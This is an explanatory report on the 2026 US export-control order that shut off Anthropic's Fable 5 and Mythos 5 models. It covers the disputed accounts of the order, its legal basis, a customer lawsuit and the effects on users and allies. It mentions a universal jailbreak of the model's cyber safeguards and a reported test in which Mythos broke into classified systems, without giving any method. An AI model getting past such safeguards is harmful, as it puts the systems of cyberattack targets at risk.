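The administration's accounts differ on how firmly Amodei said no. Sacks wrote that Amodei refused, while the officials who spoke to Politico said only that he made no commitment. Politico does not list Sacks among the people on the calls, so his account may be second-hand. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic's position "at the outset was no", while a source close to the company said that Anthropic did not refuse to resolve the issue.

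These statements conflict less than they seem to, because repairing the model and withdrawing it were separate requests. The repair that officials eventually accepted took until the end of June. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic could have acted quickly only by withdrawing the model, and neither side claims that Amodei agreed to do that. His refusal surprised officials who had heard him compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb.

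Trump was kinder, telling Axios (2026) a week later that Amodei had responded "very quickly" and "very responsibly", though he may have meant what Anthropic did after the letter. Asked whether he saw the company or Amodei as a threat to national security, he replied, "not now, but a week ago, maybe".

Officials also blame Anthropic for launching Fable 5. One told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had acknowledged at the launch that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Anthropic's side says the government knew about the release beforehand, and some accounts make the stronger claim that the government approved it. Sources close to the company told Axios and Politico that the government did not object. Another told Reuters that the government approved the release, and in a later Axios report the company claimed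 "explicit approval".

All the reports of a 90-minute deadline come from Anthropic's side, and several may come from the same person. The timing is plausible, though. If officials first asked for Amodei at noon and he was on the phone by about 1:15, a call at around 1 pm fits. A deadline set at 1 pm would have expired at 2:30, nearly three hours before the letter arrived. Anthropic may well have faced a 90-minute deadline and still spent hours talking to officials, either because officials let the deadline pass or because the Commerce Department needed the time to finish the letter.

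The claim that talks began early on Friday is harder to reconcile with the rest. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government gave no sign before the warning that it considered the export of Fable 5 a threat. Officials may have counted the hours they spent trying to reach Amodei as part of the talks.

*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, ties the 90-minute deadline to the letter, which is probably a mistake. Axios and Fortune both put the deadline before the letter, and Willison's log shows that Fable 5 was still answering more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

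Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Anthropic had a copy of a report that it could share with Katie Moussouris, a security expert. Anthropic's complaint was about the government's own evidence, which it had received only verbally.

The administration has not explained what the NSA's check consisted of. The agency had less than a day, since Amazon's warning came on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday afternoon. The government's own tests, which the US official mentioned to Axios, could have come before or after the letter. Kessler's testimony to the House committee is the fullest statement on the record. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Officials may have evaluated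 the model, because they had been studying Mythos since the spring, but Kessler did not claim that anyone had thoroughly tested Amazon's jailbreak before Lutnick signed.

Officials seem to have tried persuasion before the letter, since even Anthropic's side describes several earlier conversations. The two sides disagree about when officials decided to impose the controls. The Anthropic source told Axios that Amodei spoke to the administration after officials had said they would impose them. If so, he was trying to reverse a decision, and officials were offering him a chance to comply before it took effect.

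Another reason for doubt is that the letter covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards for a jailbreak to defeat. Some officials may have treated the two models as one. In the first report of the letter, Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official says that another company had jailbroken "Mythos". But officials had also worried for weeks about which foreign organisations were getting Mythos.

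### Chinese access to Mythos

On 13 June Albergotti reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This came from one unnamed person, and it was unclear which group was involved, how it got access or how the White House found out. In summarising the report, Nolan wrote that the group was suspected of using Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti had mentioned only access to the model.

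The Washington Post published a more detailed version two days later, citing two unnamed White House officials. As Kim (2026) relates in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations that would get early access to Mythos, which the administration had approved. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more had access but did not name them for several days, and officials began to consider export controls. When they saw the names, they found a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of ties to China. The total is close to the 150 or so organisations that Anthropic added to Project Glasswing on 2 June. The model must have been Mythos Preview, since Mythos 5 came out a week later.

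A source close to Anthropic confirmed part of this, telling Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked the company several weeks earlier to cut off a global telecoms company, and that Anthropic had done so quickly. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic said the company revoked access without any such threat.

The evidence that the telecoms company had ties to China is much weaker. Some press accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which had joined Project Glasswing in early June. SK Telecom replied that there was "no basis" for linking it with China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. South Korea's other two big operators also denied involvement. KT said an internal review had found no problem, and LG Uplus, which uses equipment from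 the Chinese company Huawei, said it had never applied for Mythos. The officials who raised the suspicion did not say what it was based on.

Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Washington Post. The Post's story traced the order to Anthropic's own conduct, which was convenient for Amazon, so its emphasis warrants some caution. But both sides say the central event happened.

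The telecoms affair explains quite well why officials had export controls in mind and why they were slow to trust Anthropic. It may also explain why they included Mythos 5. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls even before Anthropic released Fable 5. The affair explains the timing less well, because Anthropic had already cut the company off. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Albergotti that the White House did not raise Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Lutnick's letter mentioned China only as a future risk, and the reports of the letter mention no past breach.

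Albergotti also raised the risk of distillation, in which a developer copies some of a stronger model's abilities by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, but did not attribute the concern to any official. The officials who explained the order to Axios and Politico talked about jailbreaks and security. Distillation is a plausible motive for the order, but there is little evidence that it was one.

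### The government's own systems and the Pentagon dispute

On the night of the order, an administration official gave Axios another reason for keeping the model locked down. The official said the government first had to harden its national security apparatus, which could take a few weeks. This seems to conflict with Sacks's statement the next morning that the model could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. If the government needed time to protect its own systems, a quick fix by Anthropic would not have been enough.

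The official may have been thinking of a report that became public on 11 June, the day of Jassy's call. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during a test. The commentary *The Once and Future Fable 4* argues that misunderstandings had exaggerated the story and that some people in government believed the exaggerated version. Nobody has shown that the report influenced Lutnick's letter, but it would have made Amazon's warning sound much more alarming.

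Others suspected the order was revenge for a dispute with the Pentagon. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the June order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness on national security. Sacks denied any connection on the record, and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated.

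There is no direct evidence against those denials, and simple revenge is unlikely because Bessent and Wiles, who were both central to the response on 12 June, had spent the spring repairing relations with Anthropic. The earlier quarrels do seem to have made officials less willing to give the company the benefit of the doubt. "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor," one administration official told Axios, adding that those who had argued for giving it a chance now felt let down. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities for damaging the government's trust. Officials also objected that Anthropic had enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom they considered a "radical Democrat", but that was after the models had gone offline, so it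 cannot have been a reason for the order.

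## Whether export control law reaches access to an AI model

Export controls developed around things that move across borders, such as machine tools, chips and technical drawings. Customers sent Fable 5 requests over the internet and got answers back, but never received a copy of the model. Reddie (2026) wrote in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that "access to capability rather than possession of technology" crosses the border in such cases.

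The legality of Lutnick's order depends mostly on whether existing law treats access to an AI model as an export. No court is known to have ruled on the question. The Commerce Department did not answer questions from Reuters about its authority, so the government's legal position has to be inferred from the letter and from outside lawyers who have tried to argue for it.

### The letter's two legal grounds

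Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has fairly regularly used is-informed letters to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concern particular buyers that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, and public restrictions often follow. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person, which Just Security called unprecedented.

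Lutnick cited two powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act, in section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, and lets the commerce secretary control exports of emerging technology that is essential to national security. The text on FindLaw allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export needs a licence, so Congress clearly expected letters of this kind. But an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power before.

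Section 4817 covers only technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. Nothing public shows that the government took Mythos 5 or Fable 5 through this process, and the letter came three days after their launch. The department invited comments in 2018 on a long list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, which may be its best answer to this objection. Four House members asked Lutnick about the process on 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

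The other power comes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that BIS issues under the Act. *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence in certain countries. The rule names China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, and covers a few others, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial. If it had applied that policy to Anthropic, the licence requirement would have been close to a ban.

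The government can use section 744.22 without public comment, but that section applies to particular countries. Section 4817 isn't tied to a list of countries, but the process it requires takes time.

The order can stand on these grounds only if the models are items that the law covers, letting someone use them counts as exporting or releasing them, and the risk justifies a licence requirement for every foreign person in every country.

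### Whether the models are covered items

The government has a fairly strong argument on this point because the regulations define what they cover very broadly. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), they apply to everything in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere, apart from listed exclusions. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who used to work on national security law at the Justice Department, calls a model's weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls.

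BIS has no working entry for AI models on its list of controlled items, but section 744.22 lets it require a licence for "any item subject to the EAR", whether or not the item is on the list. The Biden administration added the weights of some advanced models to the list in January 2025 through its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as gone, while Mayer Brown and Reddie describe it as unenforced.

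Section 4817 is harder to satisfy because it covers only "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, such as the plans needed to build an engine. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter doesn't identify that other item. The firm adds that the department had never before tried to control a whole model, as opposed to its source code or weights.

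The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could rely on section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts software that has already spread widely. This is one of the weaker arguments against the order. Although Fable 5 had a huge number of users, Anthropic let the public use the software but kept the software itself secret. It would also be awkward for the company to argue both that it exported nothing, because customers never received the model, and that it had published the model to them. The exemption suits models whose weights anyone can download. It does not cover Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use.

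### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Most of the lawyers think the order is weakest on whether export control law reaches access to a model. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, or as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lutnick's letter used both definitions, covering "sending or taking" the models abroad and releasing them to foreign persons in the United States, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An ordinary customer's prompt does not obviously do either.

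BIS had considered similar questions in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies that ask how the rules apply to them. BIS (2009) dealt with rented computing power, and BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with programs that people use online without downloading them. The third, a 2011 opinion summarised by Latham & Watkins, dealt with foreign IT staff.

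| Year | What the company asked | What BIS answered | How it bears on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Does renting out computing power over the internet fall under the regulations? | No, if the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It need not ask customers their nationality | Helps Anthropic, though this provider could not see what its customers were running |
| 2011 | Does a cloud provider need deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data? | No, because the provider is not the exporter of that data | Little help with Anthropic's own staff, since the weights belong to Anthropic |
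| 2014 | Does a company export software when foreigners use it in the cloud? | No, even if the users are foreign governments, but there "may be export of technology" | The closest match to Fable 5, with something for each side |

The 2009 opinion is particularly awkward for the government because in it BIS told a cloud company that it didn't have to check its customers' nationality. Anthropic switched its models off for everyone because it could not do that check. But an advisory opinion applies only to the facts the company described, and the 2009 opinion says that different facts may lead to different obligations. A company that rents out raw computing power does something simpler than Anthropic, which supplies the program and generates the answers.

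The 2014 opinion's remark about technology also gives the government a possible argument that export controls apply, because a cloud program can send controlled information to a foreign user without leaving its server. BIS did not say when that would happen.

In 2016, BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* rewrote the definition of "release". Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a company releases technology or source code if a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" it, or if the company exchanges it with a foreign person orally or in writing. The Harvard Law Review quotes BIS's explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release.

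Fable 5's users never saw its weights, design or source code, so "inspection" poorly describes what they did. The part about written exchanges gives the government a stronger argument. A prompt and its answer are plainly a written exchange, so the remaining question is whether the answer contains technology.

Many members of Congress seem to think BIS lacks power over remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22. The bill would let BIS require licences when foreign persons use controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, if the commerce secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version with Ron Wyden, said people could train AI models remotely on advanced American chips and that BIS "has no authority to require a license". Mayer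 Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS needed new authority to do what Lutnick did.

That is useful but limited evidence, because the sponsors were thinking mainly of Chinese companies renting chips in data centres, and lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt rather than to create a new power. The House had also passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The current bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to the Japanese firm TIMEWELL (2026). If it becomes law, BIS will still have to write regulations specifying which items and users need a licence.

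### Dangerous answers and distillation

Rozenshtein makes the best available argument that some of the model's answers are exports. If technology means information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some cyberattack equipment and software are controlled, then an answer that explains how to build or use them is arguably technology. Anthropic would be sending that answer to a foreign person, so nobody would need to decide whether that person had received the model itself. The argument fits both officials' stated fears and the 2014 opinion.

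The argument that a model's answers can be controlled technology doesn't fit Lutnick's letter as well. The Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick required a licence for the models, not for particular answers, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help anyone build. Most of what people asked Fable 5 had nothing to do with hacking, and a contract summary is not controlled technology just because the model that wrote it could also have written an exploit.

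Rozenshtein accepts that this is the difficulty. He thinks a ban on all foreign access would need a preventive justification, that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers. The strength of that justification depends on the disputed jailbreak. It is weak if Amazon's technique gave users little that they couldn't get elsewhere, but stronger if officials had evidence of something worse. Writing on 15 June, before the letter's text was public, he called the legal framework "facially plausible" but thought it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export.

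The government could also base an argument on distillation. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, then giving that rival access is a slow way of handing over the model. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this argument, because it has often complained that DeepSeek and other foreign AI companies copy models this way.

The Harvard Law Review compares access to a model with access to object code, the form of software that computers run and people mostly can't read. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, the readable form that programmers write, but the regulations still leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export. The Review sees no reason to treat access to a model as a release because someone could laboriously copy the model, since the same possibility doesn't make object code a release.

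The comparison is good but covers only half the problem. The object code exclusion applies to foreign persons inside the United States, but a company that sends object code to another country is still exporting software. Distillation also requires many answers, so the argument would support limits on heavy users much better than a ban that applies from a user's first question.

The government's reading would also greatly affect customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a company could make a deemed export without anyone logging in to Claude. Many firms build the models into their own tools, so a foreign employee in Chicago might use Fable 5 through an internal search box without knowing it. Mayer Brown thinks the same reasoning could extend to other AI products sold through the cloud, especially security tools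 that find software flaws. The firm also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS is concerned only with models that can produce dangerous hacking material.

### Whether the risk justified a worldwide licence

Even if a prompt from abroad counts as an export, the government must still explain why it required a licence for Canadians, Japanese and Britons under a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

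A licence requirement for China alone would have added little, because Anthropic already blocked users there. A Chinese military hacker would so probably use an account in another country. Section 744.22 allows BIS to act on a risk of "diversion", meaning that an item sent to one place ends up in another.

The government also doesn't have to show that spies would use Fable 5 for weapons work. The rule's definition of a military-intelligence "end use" narrowly covers items such as those on the US Munitions List, the government's list of weapons and other military goods, but its definition of "end user" includes any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a listed country's armed forces. The Harvard Law Review criticises the letter for not explaining which end uses the models enabled, but a risk that Russia's GRU would obtain them could be enough. Mayer Brown, which is sceptical of much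 of the order, says that BIS's finding of risk "has a factual basis in public record".

But the risk of diversion would also justify restricting Americans at home, which the letter did not do. Someone in the GRU could use a stolen American account as easily as a stolen Canadian one. Nationality is also a poor guide to who will pass a model to a foreign army. Section 744.22 refers to "specific exports", but the letter covered all exports. When the commerce secretary sets the level of control under section 4817, he must consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. Lutnick may have done so, but the reports of his letter don't show it.

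Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or use. That doesn't make the order unlawful, but the government would have had to defend its breadth without earlier examples to rely on. The obvious narrower options, such as identity checks or limits on cyber requests, would have made that difficult.

### A user in Toronto and an engineer in San Francisco

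A Canadian lawyer in Toronto might ask Fable 5, running on a server in the United States, to summarise a contract. She is a foreign person, but the deemed export rule doesn't apply to her because she is outside the United States. The government would have to show that Anthropic transmitted a controlled item to Canada.

When a user in Canada asks the model for a summary, the weights stay on the server. Under the 2014 opinion, her use of the software is not an export of it. The summary goes to Canada, but it isn't information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. So under the ordinary rules, Anthropic exports nothing that needs a licence. Lutnick's letter required one anyway, because it covered both foreign persons and "any destination worldwide". On that wording, Anthropic also needed a licence to serve an American visiting Toronto.

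Suppose she asks for a working exploit and gets it. The exploit may well be technology or software itself, and Anthropic has sent it across the border, so BIS would have a reasonable case that this is an export. Canada is not one of the countries in section 744.22, so BIS would still need either some reason to think the exploit would reach one of the listed military intelligence services or a valid control under section 4817.

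The other case involves a French citizen who works at Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa and handles Fable 5's weights. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents and protected individuals. She is neither, so giving her controlled technology counts as an export to France.

The order makes much more sense here. She can open and copy the model itself, and according to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably access to technology. The 2011 opinion doesn't cover her case, because it concerned staff who could see other companies' data. She probably needed no licence before the letter, since BIS was not enforcing any control on weights, but she needed one afterwards.

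The weights look rather like object code, because a computer can run them but a person can't read them. If a court treated them as object code, giving them to her in San Francisco would not be a deemed export. France is also not on the list in section 744.22, so the government would again have to argue diversion or rely on section 4817.

If the French engineer only types questions into Claude and never accesses the weights, her position is close to the Toronto lawyer's. Because she is inside the United States, the government would have to show that technology or source code was released to her, and an ordinary answer contains neither.

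The government's legal case was strongest for a control on model weights, where the order was least useful to it. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control would barely affect ordinary users but could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5.

### Emergency powers and free speech

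The government might have had broader authority under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. The Treasury set a precedent for restricting cloud services when it used this law to stop American companies from providing some of them to Russia. Executive Order 13873, on foreign threats to American information technology, had already declared a relevant emergency.

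The Harvard Law Review finds the emergency law an even weaker legal basis. Order 13873 covers technology coming into the United States, and it asks agencies to determine which countries or persons are foreign adversaries, a category that would hardly include everyone without a US passport or green card. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Lutnick did not use the emergency law either. Mayer Brown lists only the two export control grounds, and US courts normally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time.

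The Berman Amendment stops the president from using the emergency law to block "informational materials". It protects values that come from the First Amendment to the US constitution, which guarantees freedom of speech. In FindLaw's text, the secretary may not use section 4817 to control any technology described in section 1702(b), which contains the Berman Amendment. The Harvard Law Review's statement that the export regulations have no such limit is therefore not quite right for section 4817. If Fable 5 or its answers count as informational materials, one of the letter's two grounds may face the same limit as the emergency law.

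Lutnick's order is open to a free speech objection because Fable 5's answers are mostly text. Anthropic had to get permission before sending any of that text to a foreign reader, whatever its content, and the regulations required BIS to presume against giving permission. A licence requirement for exploit code is easier to defend, because the code does something when a computer runs it, but the order treated exploits and history essays the same way.

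The government could reply that it was restricting a hacking tool and that the effect on essays was incidental. It could add that Americans at home lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Nobody has tested either argument. It is also unsettled whether a model's output is anyone's speech, and whether the relevant right belongs to Anthropic or to the people who read the answers.

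### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On 23 June, an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, took these questions to the federal district court in Washington, where it sued the government. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. The San Jose, California, company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), it depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. It described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

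Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the emergency powers law and the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets general rules for how agencies make decisions. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement in the meantime. It also made the argument about informational materials in its complaint.

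Legion was in some ways well placed to bring the case. It was American, its Canadian staff had no apparent link to a foreign army, and it could describe a specific loss. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual provisions for judicial review. Legion would probably have had to show that Lutnick exceeded his legal powers, which is harder than showing that he acted unreasonably or explained his decision badly.

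The controls lasted only another week. Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Lutnick's announcement that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, including for deemed exports. This left no order for the court to cancel in Legion's case. No ruling in the case appears to have been reported, and it is unclear whether Legion dropped it or the court dismissed it.

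A federal court will usually dismiss a case as moot once a ruling would no longer change anything. It can make an exception when the government stops doing something but remains free to start again, and Legion would have had some support for arguing that the exception applied. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented" and did not concede that the department had lacked authority in June. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reported.

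### Whether BIS has written a rule since

BIS does not appear to have issued any rule or formal guidance on access to AI models since the episode. Kessler said in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on releasing frontier models, the most capable ones, and cited the president's executive order of 2 June as the framework for now. When a Republican committee member pressed him about regulation, he said he did not think more of it "equates to more national security".

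BIS could clear up much of the confusion without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models might need a licence. BIS could also issue a new advisory opinion. As of May, the most recent opinion on its public list was from September 2023 and did not concern AI.

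A rule would leave some doubt, because BIS can't give itself a power that Congress withheld. But BIS would have to say whether a prompt sent from Toronto is an export, and explain why the answer had changed since 2014. Until BIS issues such a rule or a court decides the question, an AI company that receives a similar letter must either obey it or risk criminal penalties to find out whether it is lawful.

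## What the shutdown did to customers, cyber defenders and allies

Anthropic obeyed the order, and its customers went without Fable 5 for about 18 days. The direct damage seems to have been modest, because the models were only three days old and Anthropic kept selling its older ones. Foreign governments and companies reacted more strongly to the implication that Washington could cut them off from an American AI model overnight.

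### What stopped working

| Group | What they lost on 12 June | What they could still use | When access returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public and businesses | Fable 5 | Older Claude models | 1 July |
| American organisations on Lutnick's list | Mythos 5 | Older Claude models and, for some, Mythos Preview | From 26 June |
| Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | Older Claude models. Reports don't make clear how many kept Mythos Preview | Still under negotiation on 1 July |
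| Anthropic's foreign staff | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Older Claude models | Mythos 5 from 26 June, Fable 5 after 30 June |

Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. Those included Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, according to the blog Remote OpenClaw (2026).

Nobody has published a count of the people who lost a model they were using. Anthropic's figure of "hundreds of millions" appears to describe everyone who could have used Fable 5, and few of them can have come to rely on it in three days. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) cites a reported figure of more than 300,000 business customers, but that covers all of Anthropic's products. According to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about usage data, the research firm Forrester judged the direct loss to be limited because companies had barely begun building the model into their systems.

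Some early users lost work. The hardware site ServeTheHome was making good progress on a software project with Fable 5 when the model became unavailable, and it found Opus 4.7 and 4.8 much less accurate at the same job. Al Carns, a British MP who had resigned as armed forces minister that week, wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model. He did not name the hospitals, and a pilot that began after the launch on Tuesday could not have made much progress by Friday.

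Anthropic has not said how many of its employees the order affected. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, wrote that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading AI companies are foreign-born, and concluded that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the companies' engineers. This probably overestimates the number locked out, because many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or green card holders, whom the order did not cover.

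### Cyber defenders

Defenders had a better fallback than most customers. Some of the organisations Anthropic had chosen early kept Mythos Preview throughout, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, which cites a Bloomberg report. In Epoch AI's comparison, Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking tasks. At list prices, though, anyone who went back to Mythos Preview paid two and a half times as much for the same amount of text.

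Foreign partners may have been worse off. The Next Web wrote that the export rule determined who kept access, which suggests that some foreign organisations lost Mythos Preview too. That would seem to conflict with Anthropic's statement that its other models were unaffected. According to ComplexDiscovery, the partners added in early June were in countries including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

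The European Union's access is also unclear. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it days later. A news report, *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026), says the EU already had access by then. Neither specifies which version of Mythos the EU had.

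Nearly 80 security experts signed Alex Stamos's open letter against the order, and the list grew to nearly 150 within days. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that they wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" while Chinese models were only months behind. But they also argued that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and that professionals used several others every day. The better those other models were, the less defenders lost by using them for two or three weeks. So the signatories made a stronger case that the order was unjustified than that it did harm.

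They were more worried about the precedent. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos said the government had established that "American models can't do defensive security research". Katie Moussouris, who had seen Amazon's findings, wrote that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and that nobody could release new frontier models if the administration kept to this standard.

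Moussouris was right about the fix, at least at first, because the new classifier interrupted more harmless coding. The broader predictions have not come true. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive work than Fable 5 did. Nobody appears to have measured how many flaws went undetected or unrepaired in June, so Axios's statement that the loss "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities is plausible but unsupported by figures.

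### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the order, but has since rebounded, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a Financial Times article (Hammond, 2026). Anthropic told shareholders that its annualised revenue, a month's sales projected over a year, rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. The most optimistic investors had hoped for more than $80 billion. The company still made its first adjusted operating profit in the second quarter, which included the shutdown.

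Data from payment companies suggest the same. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* shows that Anthropic received 48% of Slash customers' spending on AI platforms in June, slightly less than OpenAI, and 68% in July. The order is unlikely to explain the whole swing, because Slash's sample is volatile and its total AI spending also fell sharply between May and June. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that the share of US businesses paying for Anthropic's products rose by 1.1 percentage points in July to 43.5%, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts it at 43.8% in August.

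Fable 5 sold poorly after its return. In its first month back, it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's data bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent on Anthropic's models. Analysts and investors told Hammond that the main reasons were Fable's high price and the fact that older models could do most business work. They considered political uncertainty a secondary factor.

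Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, also blamed data retention rules. Anthropic presented the 30-day rule as its own in its statement of 12 June, so Hammond seems to be mistaken in saying that the Trump administration imposed the rules.

### The reaction in Britain and the EU

European politicians mostly talked about dependence on foreign technology rather than the jailbreak. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president in 2027, called the order a wake-up call and wrote that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Rennolds, 2026) collected similar statements from across the political spectrum. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and the internet. Jordan Bardella, the president of France's far-right National Rally, wanted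 more support for Mistral, the French AI company. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, began with "I want my #Anthropic Claude Fable 5 back!" and also called for national models.

Officials were more careful. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, said that the most capable models now help decide who wins wars (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman on technological sovereignty, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*).

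Most of these people already wanted Europe to build more of its own technology. The European Commission had published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package had a target of €422 billion in investment over a decade but no confirmed financing. The order gave supporters of such plans a concrete example of the risk of relying on US technology. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that until that weekend "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that the US could cut off access.

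### The G7 summit

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian-les-Bains, France, three days after the order. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" with the United States.

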